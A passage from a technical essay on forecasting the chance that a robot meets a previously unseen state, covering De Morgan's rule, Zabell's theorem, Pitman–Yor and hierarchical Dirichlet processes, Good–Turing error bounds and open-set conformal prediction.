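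With $\theta = 1$ this becomes $1/(n+1)$, which is De Morgan's rule for someone who knows of no states in advance. De Morgan's general formula gives each of $t$ known states the probability $(n_j+1)/(n+t+1)$ and leaves $1/(n+t+1)$ for something new. According to Zabell, De Morgan let $t$ increase with each discovery. That version is not exchangeable, because the probability of a sequence depends on the order of its states. "Corridor, corridor, lobby" has probability $1 \times \tfrac{2}{3} \times \tfrac{1}{4} = \tfrac{1}{6}$, while "corridor, lobby, corridor" has probability $1 \times \tfrac{1}{3} \times \tfrac{2}{5} = \tfrac{2}{15}$. Zabell avoids the problem by fixing $t$ at the number of states known before the record begins.

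Zabell concludes that De Morgan's answer is far from arbitrary, because it comes from what he regards as the standard prior for ignorance about partitions. He seems right about the form of the rule but not about the value $\theta = 1$, which the limit leaves open. With $\theta = 1$ we would expect only seven or eight distinct states in 1,000 visits, but the robot has met 50. De Morgan's forecast of 0.1% is about a tenth of the forecast that fits this record.

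### The assumption that does the work

Zabell later derived a more general rule directly from assumptions about prediction. Schipper sets out this 1997 theorem, which has four conditions:

1. The random partition is exchangeable.
2. Every partition has a positive probability.
3. The probability that a known state comes next depends only on its own count and the number of visits.
4. The probability of a new state depends only on the number of distinct states so far and the number of visits.

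Together, these conditions imply the Pitman–Yor rule, with a discount $\sigma$ of at least 0 and less than 1. If we strengthen the fourth condition so that the chance of a new state depends only on the number of visits, the discount must be zero, which gives the Dirichlet process rule. Geneticists know this rule through the work of Warren Ewens.

Let $f(m,n)$ be the probability of a state that received $m$ of the $n$ visits.

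First, we compare two records with the same length and the same number of distinct states, which differ only in that one visit has moved from one state to another. By condition 4, the chance of a new state is the same in both, so the total probability of the known states must be the same too. By condition 3, only the probabilities of the two altered states differ, so one must gain what the other loses. Since this holds whatever their counts are, each extra visit must add the same amount to a state's probability. So $f(m,n)$ is linear in $m$, say $c_n m - d_n$.

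Second, a visit to state $i$ followed by one to state $j$ must be as probable as the reverse. Multiplying out the two products shows that $d_n/c_n$ must therefore be the same for every $n$. If we call this ratio $\sigma$, then $f(m,n) = c_n(m-\sigma)$.

Third, a new state followed by a return to state $i$ must be as probable as the return followed by the new state. This gives $1/c_{n+1} = 1/c_n + 1$, so $1/c_n = n + \theta$ for some constant $\theta$. The new state receives whatever the $k$ known states leave:

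$$1 - \frac{n - \sigma k}{n+\theta} = \frac{\theta + \sigma k}{n + \theta}.$$

Exchangeability alone allows any prior over infinitely long lists, but adding conditions 3 and 4 leaves only two numbers to choose.

They are also the hardest conditions to defend. Zabell himself gives an argument against the older version of condition 3, which the logician W. E. Johnson proposed for a fixed list of outcomes. Suppose we know that a die favours one face and that the other five are equally likely. If the first face comes up 20 times in 100 rolls and the others 16 times each, the first face is probably the favoured one, and we would put its probability at about 0.2. If the counts are instead 20, 40, 10, 15, 10 and 5, the second face is clearly the favoured one. The first is then one of five equally likely faces that came up 60 times between them, so its probability is about 0.12, even though its count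 is still 20.

Without these conditions, a forecast can use every frequency of frequencies. Zabell credits Alan Turing with first seeing, during his wartime codebreaking, that these numbers are informative. But the simple formula is lost, because no finite set of parameters covers all the exchangeable priors that remain. In Zabell's view, any restriction beyond symmetry between the categories assumes something about them, at least implicitly. An owner who adopts conditions 3 and 4 is therefore making a convenient but substantive claim about the building.

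### Reverse Bayesianism

Another possible justification concerns how beliefs should change after a discovery. When a Bayesian rules out some possibilities, the relative odds of the remaining ones stay the same. "Reverse Bayesianism" applies the same condition to adding a possibility, so discovering a new state should not change the relative odds of the known states. Schipper recounts that Karni and Vierø, and also Hayashi, derived this condition from assumptions about the choices of people who become aware of things they had not conceived of.

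The Pitman–Yor rule satisfies the condition. The odds of state $i$ against state $j$, before and after a visit that brings a new state, are

$$\text{before:}\quad \frac{(n_i - \sigma)/(n+\theta)}{(n_j - \sigma)/(n+\theta)} = \frac{n_i-\sigma}{n_j-\sigma},$$

$$\text{after:}\quad \frac{(n_i - \sigma)/(n+1+\theta)}{(n_j - \sigma)/(n+1+\theta)} = \frac{n_i-\sigma}{n_j-\sigma}.$$

Only the denominators change, and they cancel. The same holds for the rules of Ewens and De Morgan, which are special cases.

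Schipper proves that exchangeable beliefs about partitions do not have to satisfy the condition. His counterexample begins with one state seen once and another seen twice, and shows that exchangeability does not determine how their odds change when a third state appears. For example, suppose an owner gives equal weight to two Pitman–Yor processes, both with $\theta = 1$, one with $\sigma = 0$ and the other with $\sigma = 0.5$. After one visit to the corridor and two to the lobby, the lobby is 2.27 times as likely as the corridor to come next. If the fourth visit brings a new state, that ratio rises to 2.43.

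This change seems reasonable because a new state is evidence for the larger discount, and a larger discount lowers the probabilities of states with few visits by the largest proportion. Reverse Bayesianism therefore looks more like a consequence of treating $\sigma$ as known than a requirement of rationality. An owner who knows that $\sigma = 0$ and is unsure only about $\theta$ will always satisfy it, because the odds are then $n_i$ to $n_j$ whatever $\theta$ is.

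Schipper accepts that the condition can fail for good reasons, for example when a discovery changes how a person interprets events they already knew about. He sees no such reason in plain sampling. He also discusses a rule by the philosopher Theo Kuipers that violates both reverse Bayesianism and exchangeability. The rule gives a new state the probability $(k + \delta/2)/(n+\delta)$, where $\delta$ is a positive constant. With $\delta = 2$, the robot's forecast would be 5.1%, roughly the share of past visits that brought something new. The rule does not account for the tendency of discoveries to become rarer.

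### How people judge the chance of something new

*None of the above* (Navarro and Kemp, 2017) tested whether people's expectations follow these rules. Navarro and Kemp start from Zabell's conditions and assume that at least two categories exist, which removes a third parameter from his full theorem. This gives three priors: the Dirichlet process, the Pitman–Yor process, and a Pitman–Yor process with $\theta = 0$. Each has two versions, one with fixed parameters and one with parameters learned from the record.

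In the first experiment, 200 online workers saw lists of insects caught at 29 imaginary sites, with species identified only by codes such as "GX12". The lists covered every way of dividing up to six insects among species. For each site, participants used a slider to give the probability that the next insect would belong to a new species. The main analysis used 158 people, after Navarro and Kemp set aside those who seemed to have reversed the scale or answered at random. They looked for three effects:

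- **Familiar addition.** One more insect of a known species lowered the judged chance of a new species by 9.2 percentage points on average.
- **Novel addition.** One more insect of a new species raised it by 7.5 points.
- **Transfer.** Moving an insect from a common species to a rarer one, with the totals unchanged, made almost no difference (0.3 points).

A Dirichlet process with fixed $\theta$ cannot produce the second effect, since its forecast falls with every observation. Condition 4 prevents any prior with fixed parameters from producing the third. A prior that learns $\sigma$ can produce it, because an uneven record is evidence for a larger $\sigma$. With $\theta = 0$ and a uniform prior on $\sigma$, the predicted chance of a new species is 23% after six species with two insects each, and 36% after one species with seven insects and five with one each.

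The lists in the first experiment were too short to reveal the transfer effect, so a second experiment used 12 insects and 32 ways of dividing them. Another 200 people took part, and the main analysis included 161 of them. This time the effect appeared, with very strong statistical support, but it was small, at about 0.9 points for each insect moved.

A third experiment, with data from 399 people, also varied how much the final object looked like known ones. Participants saw objects with labels from an alien language, then gave the last one an old label or called it new. They chose "new" 47% of the time when the object resembled the nearest known one and 71% when it did not. More examples of a distant category made people less willing to choose "new", although hardly anyone thought the object belonged to that category. The novel addition effect disappeared in this experiment, so it may be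 less robust than it appeared in the first two.

The table gives the sum of squared errors between each fitted prior and people's average answers. Lower is better, and only comparisons within a column are meaningful.

| Prior | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dirichlet, fixed $\theta$ | 1.138 | 1.147 | 0.27 |
| Dirichlet, learned $\theta$ | 0.042 | 0.643 | 0.12 |
| Pitman–Yor with $\theta = 0$, fixed $\sigma$ | 0.039 | 0.030 | 0.23 |
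| Pitman–Yor with $\theta = 0$, learned $\sigma$ | 0.030 | 0.021 | 0.19 |
| Pitman–Yor, both fixed | 0.030 | 0.027 | 0.22 |
| Pitman–Yor, both learned | 0.035 | 0.014 | 0.06 |

The Pitman–Yor process with both parameters learned does best overall, but it also has the most adjustable settings, which alone could explain a good fit. Navarro and Kemp therefore simulated it over a wide range of settings, and it always predicted all three effects in the direction people showed. They also tried 11 simple rules of thumb, such as counting the species seen once, and each missed at least one of the effects.

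These results describe people's expectations but don't show that those expectations are accurate, because the sites were imaginary and had no true answer. In the second experiment, the best-fitting fixed values were $\theta = -0.25$ and $\sigma = 0.92$. Applied to the robot's record, they give a forecast of 4.6%, about four times what the record supports. But people in that experiment answered after seeing only 12 insects, and someone who learns the discount would presumably lower it over 1,000 visits.

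### Does the answer depend on the language?

A more radical objection is that probabilities for unprecedented events reflect the language someone uses to state the hypotheses. The forum post *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* makes this case, mainly about the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe. It considers an ideal reasoner who halves a hypothesis's prior probability for each extra bit of length. That length depends on the language, since one language may have a short expression for "AI systems pursue the wrong goals" while another may need a long paraphrase.

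Suppose one hypothesis puts the chance of catastrophe at 90% and another puts it at 10%. If the first is three bits shorter in one language, it starts with odds of 8 to 1, and the overall chance of catastrophe is 81%. If it is three bits longer in another language, the odds reverse and the chance is 19%. The post argues that evidence cannot bring people who use the two languages closer together, as it normally would, because both hypotheses predict the uneventful history we have observed. Evidence may even widen their disagreement. If an AI system finds many security flaws in software, one person may take this as a sign that capabilities are outrunning control, and the other as a warning that will prompt regulation.

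The author concedes that the disagreement cannot exceed the description length needed to translate between the languages, and that it can shrink if the two sides agree in advance on an observable precursor and what seeing it would mean.

An uneventful history can sometimes separate the hypotheses. If one implies a 10% chance of catastrophe every year and the other 0.1%, then 20 quiet years favour the second by about 8 to 1, enough to cancel a three-bit prior advantage for the first. The claim that such a history cannot separate them is therefore too strong as a general rule, though it holds for hypotheses that place all the danger beyond a threshold nobody has reached yet.

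The objection applies much less to new-state forecasts. Each visit either brings a new state or doesn't, so every visit tests rival forecasts. Renaming the states makes no difference, because a partition contains no names. Schipper makes a similar point in reply to the economist Witt, who complained that Zabell's theory covers only novelties whose meaning people already know. Schipper holds that the theory concerns when novelties occur, not what they mean.

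The language still matters, partly because the forecast depends on how finely the software labels states. Adding "morning" or "afternoon" to every label would raise the forecast.

Two owners can also disagree about what a new state will be. Suppose both use the same Dirichlet process with $\theta = 10.9$, but one thinks that 1% of new states would be falls down the stairs and the other thinks 10%. After 1,000 visits without a fall, their probabilities that the next visit brings one are 0.011% and 0.11%. Both figures shrink as the record grows, but the second remains ten times the first until the robot falls. The owners agree exactly on the chance of a new state, but they can't use the record to settle how dangerous it is likely to be. To make progress, they would need a precursor of the kind the post recommends, such as an agreement that frequent skids near the stairs should raise both estimates.

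## How accurate the estimate is when the order of the data does not matter

For the robot's record, the Dirichlet process and the Good–Turing estimator both put the chance of a new state at 1.1%, but they use different facts. The Dirichlet process uses the 50 distinct states the robot visited, while Good–Turing uses only the 11 it visited once. The agreement is encouraging, but it doesn't show how close 1.1% is to the true chance.

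### Leaving out one visit

We can remove one visit from the record and check whether its state appears among the other 999. The state is missing only if the robot visited it exactly once, and a robot with only those 999 visits would then have found it new. Repeating this for every visit gives 11 new states in 1,000 trials, or 1.1%.

This average is a sensible forecast because, in an exchangeable sequence, the visit left out might just as well have been the last. (The argument breaks down when successive states depend on each other.)

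Suppose a fixed distribution gives state $j$ the probability $p_j$, and let $m_r$ be the number of states with exactly $r$ visits. State $j$ has exactly one visit with probability $n p_j (1-p_j)^{n-1}$, so

$$E\left[\frac{m_1}{n}\right] = \sum_j p_j (1-p_j)^{n-1}.$$

The right-hand side multiplies the probability of each state by the chance that $n-1$ visits all miss it, so it is the expected missing mass after $n-1$ visits, as Mossel and Ohannessian (2015) point out in *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass*. The estimator is therefore exactly right on average for a record one visit shorter. The extra visit lowers the expected missing mass by about $2m_2/n^2$. If five of the robot's states have two visits each, the reduction is only 0.001 percentage points.

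The same argument gives the total probability of the states visited $r$ times. A left-out visit belongs to a state with $r$ other visits if that state was visited $r+1$ times, so the estimate is $(r+1)m_{r+1}/n$. Five states were visited twice, so the 11 states visited once have an estimated total probability of 1%, or about 0.09% each.

Good–Turing does not work well for larger $r$ because the counts become too irregular. *Bayesian nonparametric inference for discovery probabilities* (Arbel, Favaro and colleagues, 2015) reports a simulated sample of 1,000 observations in which no species appeared exactly six times. Good–Turing therefore estimated the total probability of the species seen five times as zero, when the true value was 2.2%.

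### Error bounds for any distribution

An estimator that is right on average can still be far off for a particular record. The size of the error is easiest to calculate if the number of visits is random, with a Poisson distribution of mean $n$, because the counts for different states are then independent.

State $j$ adds $1/n$ to the error if the robot visits it once, which has probability $np_j e^{-np_j}$. It subtracts $p_j$ if the robot never visits it, which has probability $e^{-np_j}$. Otherwise it contributes nothing. These contributions average to zero, so the mean squared error is the sum of their average squares:

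$$\sum_j \left(\frac{p_j}{n} + p_j^2\right) e^{-np_j} = \frac{E[m_1] + 2E[m_2]}{n^2}.$$

With 11 states visited once and five visited twice, the typical error is $\sqrt{21}/1{,}000$, or about 0.46 percentage points.

We can also bound the error without knowing anything about the distribution. Each term in the sum equals $p_j/n$ times $(1+np_j)e^{-np_j}$, and $(1+x)e^{-x}$ is never more than 1. Since the probabilities add up to 1, the mean squared error is at most $1/n$. For 1,000 visits, the root-mean-square error is at most 3.2 percentage points. By Chebyshev's inequality, the error exceeds 14 points at most 5% of the time.

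Mossel and Ohannessian credit McAllester and Schapire with the first study of such guarantees for Good–Turing within learning theory, published in 2000. That study and several later refinements concerned the absolute error, which is the difference between the estimate and the missing mass. An absolute guarantee of this size is somewhat useful when the missing mass is 50%, but when the estimate is 1.1%, it shows little more than that the missing mass is probably not large.

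### Why Bayesian and Good–Turing estimates agree

The Pitman–Yor process gives the states with $r$ visits a total probability of $(r-\sigma)m_r/(n+\theta)$. Good–Turing uses $m_{r+1}$ instead of $m_r$. Favaro, Nipoti and Teh (2014), in *Rediscovery of Good-Turing estimators via Bayesian nonparametrics*, proved that the two estimates still agree in the limit of a long record if the data come from a Pitman–Yor process with $\sigma$ above 0.

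The proof relies on the fact that, as the record grows, the proportion of distinct states with $r$ visits settles at

$$q_r = \frac{\sigma(1-\sigma)(2-\sigma)\cdots(r-1-\sigma)}{r!}.$$

For example, $q_1 = \sigma$ and $q_2 = \sigma(1-\sigma)/2$. It follows that $(r+1)q_{r+1} = (r-\sigma)q_r$. Multiplying both sides by $k/n$ gives

$$(r+1)\frac{q_{r+1}k}{n} = (r-\sigma)\frac{q_r k}{n}.$$

The left side is the Good–Turing formula with $q_{r+1}k$ in place of the observed count. The right side is the Pitman–Yor estimate once $\theta$ is negligible compared with $n$. For new states, both give $\sigma k/n$. Good had recommended smoothing the irregular counts as a practical fix, and the result shows that a Pitman–Yor prior does something very similar automatically. Favaro and colleagues conjectured that the same smoothing rule holds for other Gibbs-type priors, and Arbel and colleagues proved it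 for those with $\sigma$ between 0 and 1.

A sample can be far too small for the limit to be accurate. For the *Naegleria gruberi* genes from cells grown without oxygen, the smoothing rule gives a new gene a probability of $0.656 \times 631/969$, or 42.7%, compared with about 51% under the full Pitman–Yor rule. The two differ because the fitted $\theta$, about 155, is too large to ignore next to 969 fragments.

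An exact version exists for states already in the record. Good's original formula for the probability of a single state with $r$ visits uses expected counts:

$$\frac{r+1}{n+1} \cdot \frac{E[m_{r+1} \text{ in } n+1 \text{ visits}]}{E[m_r \text{ in } n \text{ visits}]}.$$

Nobody knows the true distribution, so the familiar estimator replaces these expectations with observed counts. In *Exact Good-Turing characterization of the two-parameter Poisson-Dirichlet superpopulation model*, Cerquetti (2019) instead calculated them under a Pitman–Yor prior. The formula then gives exactly the Bayesian answer, $(r-\sigma)/(n+\theta)$, for a record of any length.

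We can check this for the Dirichlet process with $\theta = 10.9$. We expect 10.79 states to have exactly one visit after 1,000 visits, and 5.34 to have exactly two after 1,001. Good's formula gives $(2/1{,}001) \times (5.34/10.79)$, or 0.099%, which matches $1/1{,}010.9$.

Cerquetti also found that the Pitman–Yor process is the only Gibbs-type prior for which this works. Good's formula uses only the visits to the state in question. Under other Gibbs-type priors, the probability of a known state also depends on how many distinct states the robot has met, so a Bayesian estimate, which uses the whole record, gives a different answer.

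### Credible intervals

A Bayesian can also give a credible interval, a range that contains the missing mass with a stated posterior probability. Arbel and colleagues showed that, under a Pitman–Yor prior, the missing mass has a Beta$(\theta + \sigma k,\; n - \sigma k)$ posterior. For the robot, the Dirichlet process with $\theta = 10.9$ gives a 95% interval of about 0.5% to 1.8%.

Arbel and colleagues applied the method to two samples of *Naegleria gruberi* gene fragments, using the values of $\theta$ and $\sigma$ that made each sample most probable. The table gives the estimated chance that the next fragment comes from a new gene, with 95% intervals in brackets.

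| Cells grown | Fragments | Distinct genes | Good–Turing | Pitman–Yor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With oxygen | 959 | 473 | 36.1% (29.3–42.9%) | 36.1% (33.1–39.1%) |
| Without oxygen | 969 | 631 | 50.7% (45.1–56.2%) | 50.9% (47.8–53.7%) |

The estimates are almost identical, but the Bayesian intervals are about half as wide. The distribution-free bound from Chebyshev's inequality allows an error of 14 points either way.

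The true value is unknown for the genes, so Arbel and colleagues also simulated data from a power law in which the $z$th species has a probability proportional to $z^{-1.1}$. They drew 500 samples of 1,000 observations each, sorted the samples by number of distinct species, divided them into five equal groups and picked one at random from each group. The true chance that the next observation would be a new species was close to 60% in all five. The Pitman–Yor intervals extended about 3 percentage points either side of the estimate and contained the true value in four of the five samples. In the sample with the most species, the interval ran from 60.3% to 66.4%, just above the true value of 59.9%.

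Five samples are too few to establish how often the intervals fail, and the way they were chosen guaranteed that one would be unusually rich. The Good–Turing intervals contained the true value every time, but they extended about 14 points either side of the estimate. Much of that width probably comes from the method used to construct them, since the error formula derived above gives only about 5 points for the same samples.

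There are two reasons to think the Bayesian intervals are somewhat too narrow. They leave out the uncertainty in the fitted values of $\theta$ and $\sigma$. The simulation also favoured the Pitman–Yor process, because the simulated data followed a power law. This power law corresponds to a discount of $1/1.1$, or about 0.91, and the fitted discounts were between 0.905 and 0.920.

### What a wrong tail assumption costs

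The tail of a distribution describes how quickly the probabilities fall from one rare state to the next. The number of states seen exactly once, $m_1$, is informative about the tail because it rises by one when a new state appears and falls by one when a state seen once appears again. Under the Dirichlet process, the first event has probability $\theta/(n+\theta)$ and the second has probability $m_1/(n+\theta)$. These are equal when $m_1 = \theta$, so $m_1$ fluctuates around $\theta$ however long the record becomes. Under a Pitman–Yor process with $\sigma$ above 0, new states appear more often than states seen once recur, so $m_1$ keeps growing.

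This is why the robot's count of 11 such states fits the Dirichlet process much better than the Pitman–Yor process with $\sigma = 0.5$, which predicts about 25. Under that Pitman–Yor process, the chance of seeing 11 or fewer would be well under 1 in 10,000.

An owner who assumed $\theta = 1$ and $\sigma = 0.5$ anyway would forecast 2.6%, with a 95% interval of about 1.7% to 3.7%, which excludes the 1.1% that the record supports. A wrong assumption can also make the estimate too low. The best-fitting Dirichlet process for the genes from cells grown without oxygen gives an interval of about 42% to 47%, entirely below the Good–Turing estimate of 50.7%. Both intervals look precise because they are calculated as if the shape of the tail were known.

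Programs that predict the next word must assign a probability to words that have not yet followed the current one. According to Mossel and Ohannessian, an early model with a Dirichlet prior was not very effective, partly because word frequencies have heavier tails than the Dirichlet process produces. Later models used the Pitman–Yor process.

The number of states seen once does not fully determine which model is right. A Pitman–Yor process with $\theta = 0$ and $\sigma = 0.22$ also predicts 11 such states and gives the same 1.1% forecast, so it fits the current record as well as the Dirichlet process does. But if the record grew to 100,000 visits, its expected forecast would be about 0.030%, nearly three times the Dirichlet process's 0.011%.

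### The limits of learning the missing mass

Mossel and Ohannessian proved that no estimator works for every tail if we measure the error relative to the missing mass. For every estimator, there is some distribution for which the relative error does not shrink to zero as the record grows.

Their proof starts with the probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and splits each one after the first between a pair of states. One state in each pair gets a quarter of that probability and the other gets three quarters, but this assignment is not an input to the estimator.

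If a record contains every state up to the first member of some pair and nothing beyond it, the missing mass consists of the second member and all the later pairs. If that pair has a total probability of one unit, the later pairs also add up to one unit. The missing mass is therefore 1.25 units if the first member is larger, or 1.75 units if the second is larger.

The number of visits to the first member does not reliably tell the robot which arrangement it faces. At the record lengths used in the proof, the expected number is only about 0.8 or 2.4, so the same record can easily arise either way. An estimator has to give the same answer for that record in both cases, and even the best compromise is wrong by a sixth in at least one of them. A longer record lets the robot resolve this pair, but the same problem then arises with a later pair. Mossel and Ohannessian choose the arrangement of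 each pair to make the estimator fail, which gives a single distribution that the estimator never fully learns.

The theorem guarantees only that the relative error exceeds 0.01% with a probability of more than 0.01%, at infinitely many record lengths. Mossel and Ohannessian didn't try to make these figures as large as possible, but the result rules out only arbitrarily good relative accuracy. It doesn't rule out an estimate within a factor of two of the true value.

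Assumptions about the tail can make it possible to learn the missing mass. Mossel and Ohannessian cite a result that the relative error of Good–Turing shrinks to zero whenever the expected number of states seen once grows without limit, as it does for power laws. The missing mass can also be learned for a light tail if the tail's shape is simple enough. For example, if the probabilities fall by a constant but unknown ratio, estimating that ratio is enough.

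Heavy tails produce more new states, but they also make the rate of new states easier to estimate. When the missing mass is small, its posterior standard deviation is roughly $1/\sqrt{\theta + \sigma k}$ of its mean. Under the Dirichlet process with $\theta = 10.9$, this ratio is still 30% after a million visits, even if the owner knows $\theta$ exactly. Under the Pitman–Yor process with $\theta = 1$ and $\sigma = 0.5$, it falls to about 6% by 100,000 visits because $k$ grows as the robot keeps finding new states.

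### When the rare states are the dangerous ones

Absolute error is often the right measure. If the robot only spends a minute asking for help when it meets a new state, an error of 0.3 percentage points adds three minutes to every 1,000 visits. Relative error matters more if new states can cause serious harm, because the expected number of accidents is proportional to the missing mass.

After 100,000 visits, the three models discussed above, in which $\sigma$ is 0, 0.22 and 0.5, forecast missing masses of 0.011%, 0.030% and 0.26%. Suppose one new state in 100 is dangerous, and a fleet of robots makes a million visits. The fleet should expect about one dangerous new state under the first model, three under the second and 26 under the third. The distribution-free bound for a record of 100,000 visits allows a typical error of up to 0.32 percentage points, which is too large to distinguish between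 the three forecasts.

An owner who needs to know whether to expect one accident or 26 must therefore make an assumption about the tail. The states seen once are a good check on that assumption, but only for states about as rare as those that have begun to appear in the record.

### Testing whether the next label is new

Conformal prediction gives a different kind of guarantee, which needs no assumption about the tail. It produces a set of possible labels for each input and, if the data are exchangeable, guarantees that the set contains the true label with a chosen probability. The standard version fails if the true label may be new, because its sets include only labels from the record. For example, if the labels come from a Dirichlet process with $\theta = 100$, the next label after 100 observations is new with probability 50%. The sets can therefore contain the true label at most 50% of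 the time, even if the target is 90%.

Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Inference for Open-Set and Imbalanced Classification*, deal with this by testing the hypothesis that the next label is new. The simplest version of their test has the p-value

$$\frac{m_1 + 1}{n+1},$$

which is 12/1,001 or 1.2% for the robot. It comes from the same idea as leaving out one visit. If the next state is new, the extended record has 12 states with one visit, and the last visit is to one of them. Since any of the 1,001 visits could equally well have come last, the chance of this is 12/1,001. Xie and colleagues proved that no valid p-value calculated from these counts alone, without randomisation, can be smaller.

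A small p-value here is evidence that the state is *not* new. For any threshold $u$, the probability that both the state is new and the p-value is at most $u$ is guaranteed to be at most $u$. This guarantee is weak when new states are rare. With a threshold of 2%, the robot could rule out a new state on this visit and on every similar one and still satisfy the guarantee, even though it would be wrong about every new state it met.

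A more useful version scores how closely the new input resembles inputs from well-known states. It then counts how many of the 11 inputs from states seen once score at least as high, adds one, and divides by 1,001 to get the p-value. The p-value is 0.1% if the new input scores higher than all 11, and 1.2% if it scores lower than all of them. In simulations, this version ruled out new labels more often than the version based on counts alone.

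Xie and colleagues add a placeholder for "some new label" to the prediction set unless the test rules it out. They tried this on data simulated from Dirichlet processes and on photographs of celebrities, some of whom did not appear in the training data. When new labels were common, the standard method fell short of its target, while theirs met it. They used cross-validation to decide how to divide the permitted error between the parts of the method. The proof doesn't cover this step, although it worked well in these experiments.

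They also provide a test of the opposite hypothesis, that the label is already in the record. Rejecting this hypothesis would justify a warning that the state is new, but it is much harder to reject. The test has to rule out every number of previous visits that occurs in the record, and the recommended settings give little weight to large numbers of visits. At least one of the robot's states has 26 or more visits, which alone keeps the combined p-value above 0.4, so the test could not show that the robot had met a new state, however strange the input looked.

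*Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen* (2025) proposes using an adaptation of Good–Turing to decide when to stop sampling answers from a generative model. Such a model can produce many different answers to the same question, and the correct one may not be among those sampled so far. The method estimates how fast the missing mass is falling and stops when that rate is too low to justify another query. For the robot, the rate found earlier is only 0.001 percentage points per visit, even though a missing mass of about 1.1% remains.

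## Sharing states across contexts with a hierarchical Dirichlet process

The estimates so far treat all the robot's visits as one sample. But a robot that works on several floors may have spent months on the ground floor and a single afternoon on the fifth. A state that is routine on one floor may also be rare on another. When the robot returns to the fifth floor, its owner may want to know how likely it is to encounter a state it hasn't encountered on that floor, and how likely it is to encounter one it hasn't encountered anywhere.

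A context is any circumstance that affects which states are likely, such as the floor, the time of day or the state the robot has just left. The hierarchical Dirichlet process gives each context its own Dirichlet process, and all of these draw their states from a shared pool.

### Why separate processes never share a state

The simplest approach would be to give each floor its own Dirichlet process with the same smooth base distribution $H$. Each process draws its new labels from $H$, and because each label has probability zero under $H$, two floors would never draw the same one. Even if the robot had met "lift lobby, crowded" on all four other floors, the fifth floor's process would give that state a probability of zero until it appeared there.

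*Hierarchical Dirichlet Processes* (Teh, Jordan and colleagues, 2005) points out that letting all the floors share an unknown parameter of $H$, such as its mean, would give them similar states, but they would still have none in common as long as $H$ is smooth.

A base distribution with a fixed list of labels would let floors share states, but it would also fix how probable each state is in advance. Suppose $H$ gives 200 labels the same probability, each floor has a concentration of 5, and the robot has made 20 visits to the fifth floor without meeting a crowded lobby. The chance of meeting one on the next visit is then $\tfrac{5}{25} \times \tfrac{1}{200}$, or 0.1%, no matter how common crowded lobbies are on the other floors.

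Teh and colleagues solve this by drawing the base distribution itself from a Dirichlet process:

$$G_0 \sim \text{DP}(\gamma, H), \qquad G_j \sim \text{DP}(\alpha, G_0) \text{ for each context } j.$$

The shared pool $G_0$ is a draw from a Dirichlet process, so all its probability is divided among distinct states, and every floor's distribution $G_j$ gives different weights to those same states. The concentration $\alpha$ (unrelated to Fisher's $\alpha$) controls how closely the floors follow the pool. If a state has a 20% share of the pool, its share on any one floor is also 20% on average, with a standard deviation of about 16 percentage points when $\alpha = 5$ and 4 points when $\alpha = 100$. The other concentration, $\gamma$, controls how readily new states appear in the pool.

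### The restaurant franchise

To get predictions from this model, Teh and colleagues extend the Chinese restaurant process to a franchise of restaurants with a common menu. Each floor is a restaurant, each visit is a customer, and each state is a dish. Everyone at a table eats the same dish, but several tables can serve it, even within one restaurant. Each visit to floor $j$ then goes as follows:

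1. With probability $n_{jt}/(n_j + \alpha)$, the visit joins table $t$ and has that table's state. Here $n_{jt}$ is the number of earlier visits at the table and $n_j$ is the number of earlier visits to the floor.
2. Otherwise, with probability $\alpha/(n_j+\alpha)$, the visit opens a new table.
3. A new table takes state $k$ from the pool with probability $m_k/(m+\gamma)$, where $m_k$ is the number of tables on all floors that serve state $k$ and $m$ is the total number of tables. With probability $\gamma/(m+\gamma)$, it takes a state that has never appeared on any floor.

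Suppose $\alpha = 5$ and $\gamma = 2$. The robot's first visit must open a table with a new state, say the corridor. The second visit, on the same floor, joins that table with probability 1/6. It opens another table with probability 5/6, and that table serves the corridor with probability 1/3 and a new state with probability 2/3. The chance of a new state on the second visit is therefore 5/9. Suppose the second visit brings a new state, the lobby, and the robot then goes to another floor for the first time. This visit must open a table, which serves the corridor with probability 1/4, the lobby with probability 1/4 and a new state with probability 1/2.

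The record doesn't show the tables. If the second visit had also been to the corridor, it could have joined the existing table or opened a second one that also served the corridor. The probability that it opened a second table would in that case be 5/8. Software that uses this model therefore has to estimate the number of tables, usually by simulating many seatings consistent with the record.

Each table represents one occasion on which a floor drew from the pool, so a state's table count reflects how widely it has spread across floors more than how often it occurs. Suppose a state has a 20% share of the pool, again with $\alpha = 5$. If the robot visits it 1,000 times on one floor, those visits will occupy about 7 or 8 tables on average, compared with about 52 if it visits the state 100 times on each of ten floors. A long stay on the ground floor therefore has only a limited effect on what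 the robot expects to find upstairs.

### New to the robot or only new to the floor

The two forecasts the owner wanted follow from these steps. A state that is new to the robot can appear only if the visit opens a table and that table takes a new state from the pool, so

$$P(\text{new to the robot}) = \frac{\alpha}{n_j + \alpha} \cdot \frac{\gamma}{m + \gamma}.$$

A state that the robot knows only from other floors also needs a new table, since no table on this floor serves it. If $m_{\text{other}}$ is the number of tables that serve such states, then

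$$P(\text{new to the floor only}) = \frac{\alpha}{n_j + \alpha} \cdot \frac{m_{\text{other}}}{m + \gamma}.$$

Suppose a newly installed robot has made 20 visits to each of five floors. We take $\alpha = 5$ and $\gamma = 2$ and assume that the visits occupy 38 tables, 10 of which serve states the robot has never met on the fifth floor. The next visit to the fifth floor then has these probabilities:

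| How the next state arises | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Joins a table on this floor | 20/25 | 80% |
| New table, state already met on this floor | 5/25 × 28/40 | 14% |
| New table, state met only on other floors | 5/25 × 10/40 | 5% |
| New table, state never met anywhere | 5/25 × 2/40 | 1% |

The 20% chance of a new table is more than three times the 6% chance of a state new to the floor in either sense, because most new tables serve a state the floor already has.

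If the robot went to a new sixth floor, its first visit to a state there would have to open a table. That state would have a 5% chance of being one the robot had never met anywhere and a 95% chance of being one it knew from another floor. A separate Dirichlet process for the sixth floor would assign probability 1 to the first state being new, so an alarm based on it would go off every time the robot reached an unfamiliar floor.

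An alarm should distinguish between the two kinds of new state because the robot has experience with only one of them. If it meets a wet-floor sign on the fifth floor for the first time but has driven around such signs on the ground floor, it can use that experience. The case for asking for help is much stronger when it has never met the state anywhere. If the alarm treated both kinds alike, five out of six alarms would concern states known from other floors, at the rates in the table.

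The two kinds of state also have different baseline rates. As before, three or more states new to the robot in 20 visits would be a good reason to suspect a change, but three or more known only from other floors would be just mildly surprising. The chance of that is about 7.5% if the rate stays at 5% and visits are independent.

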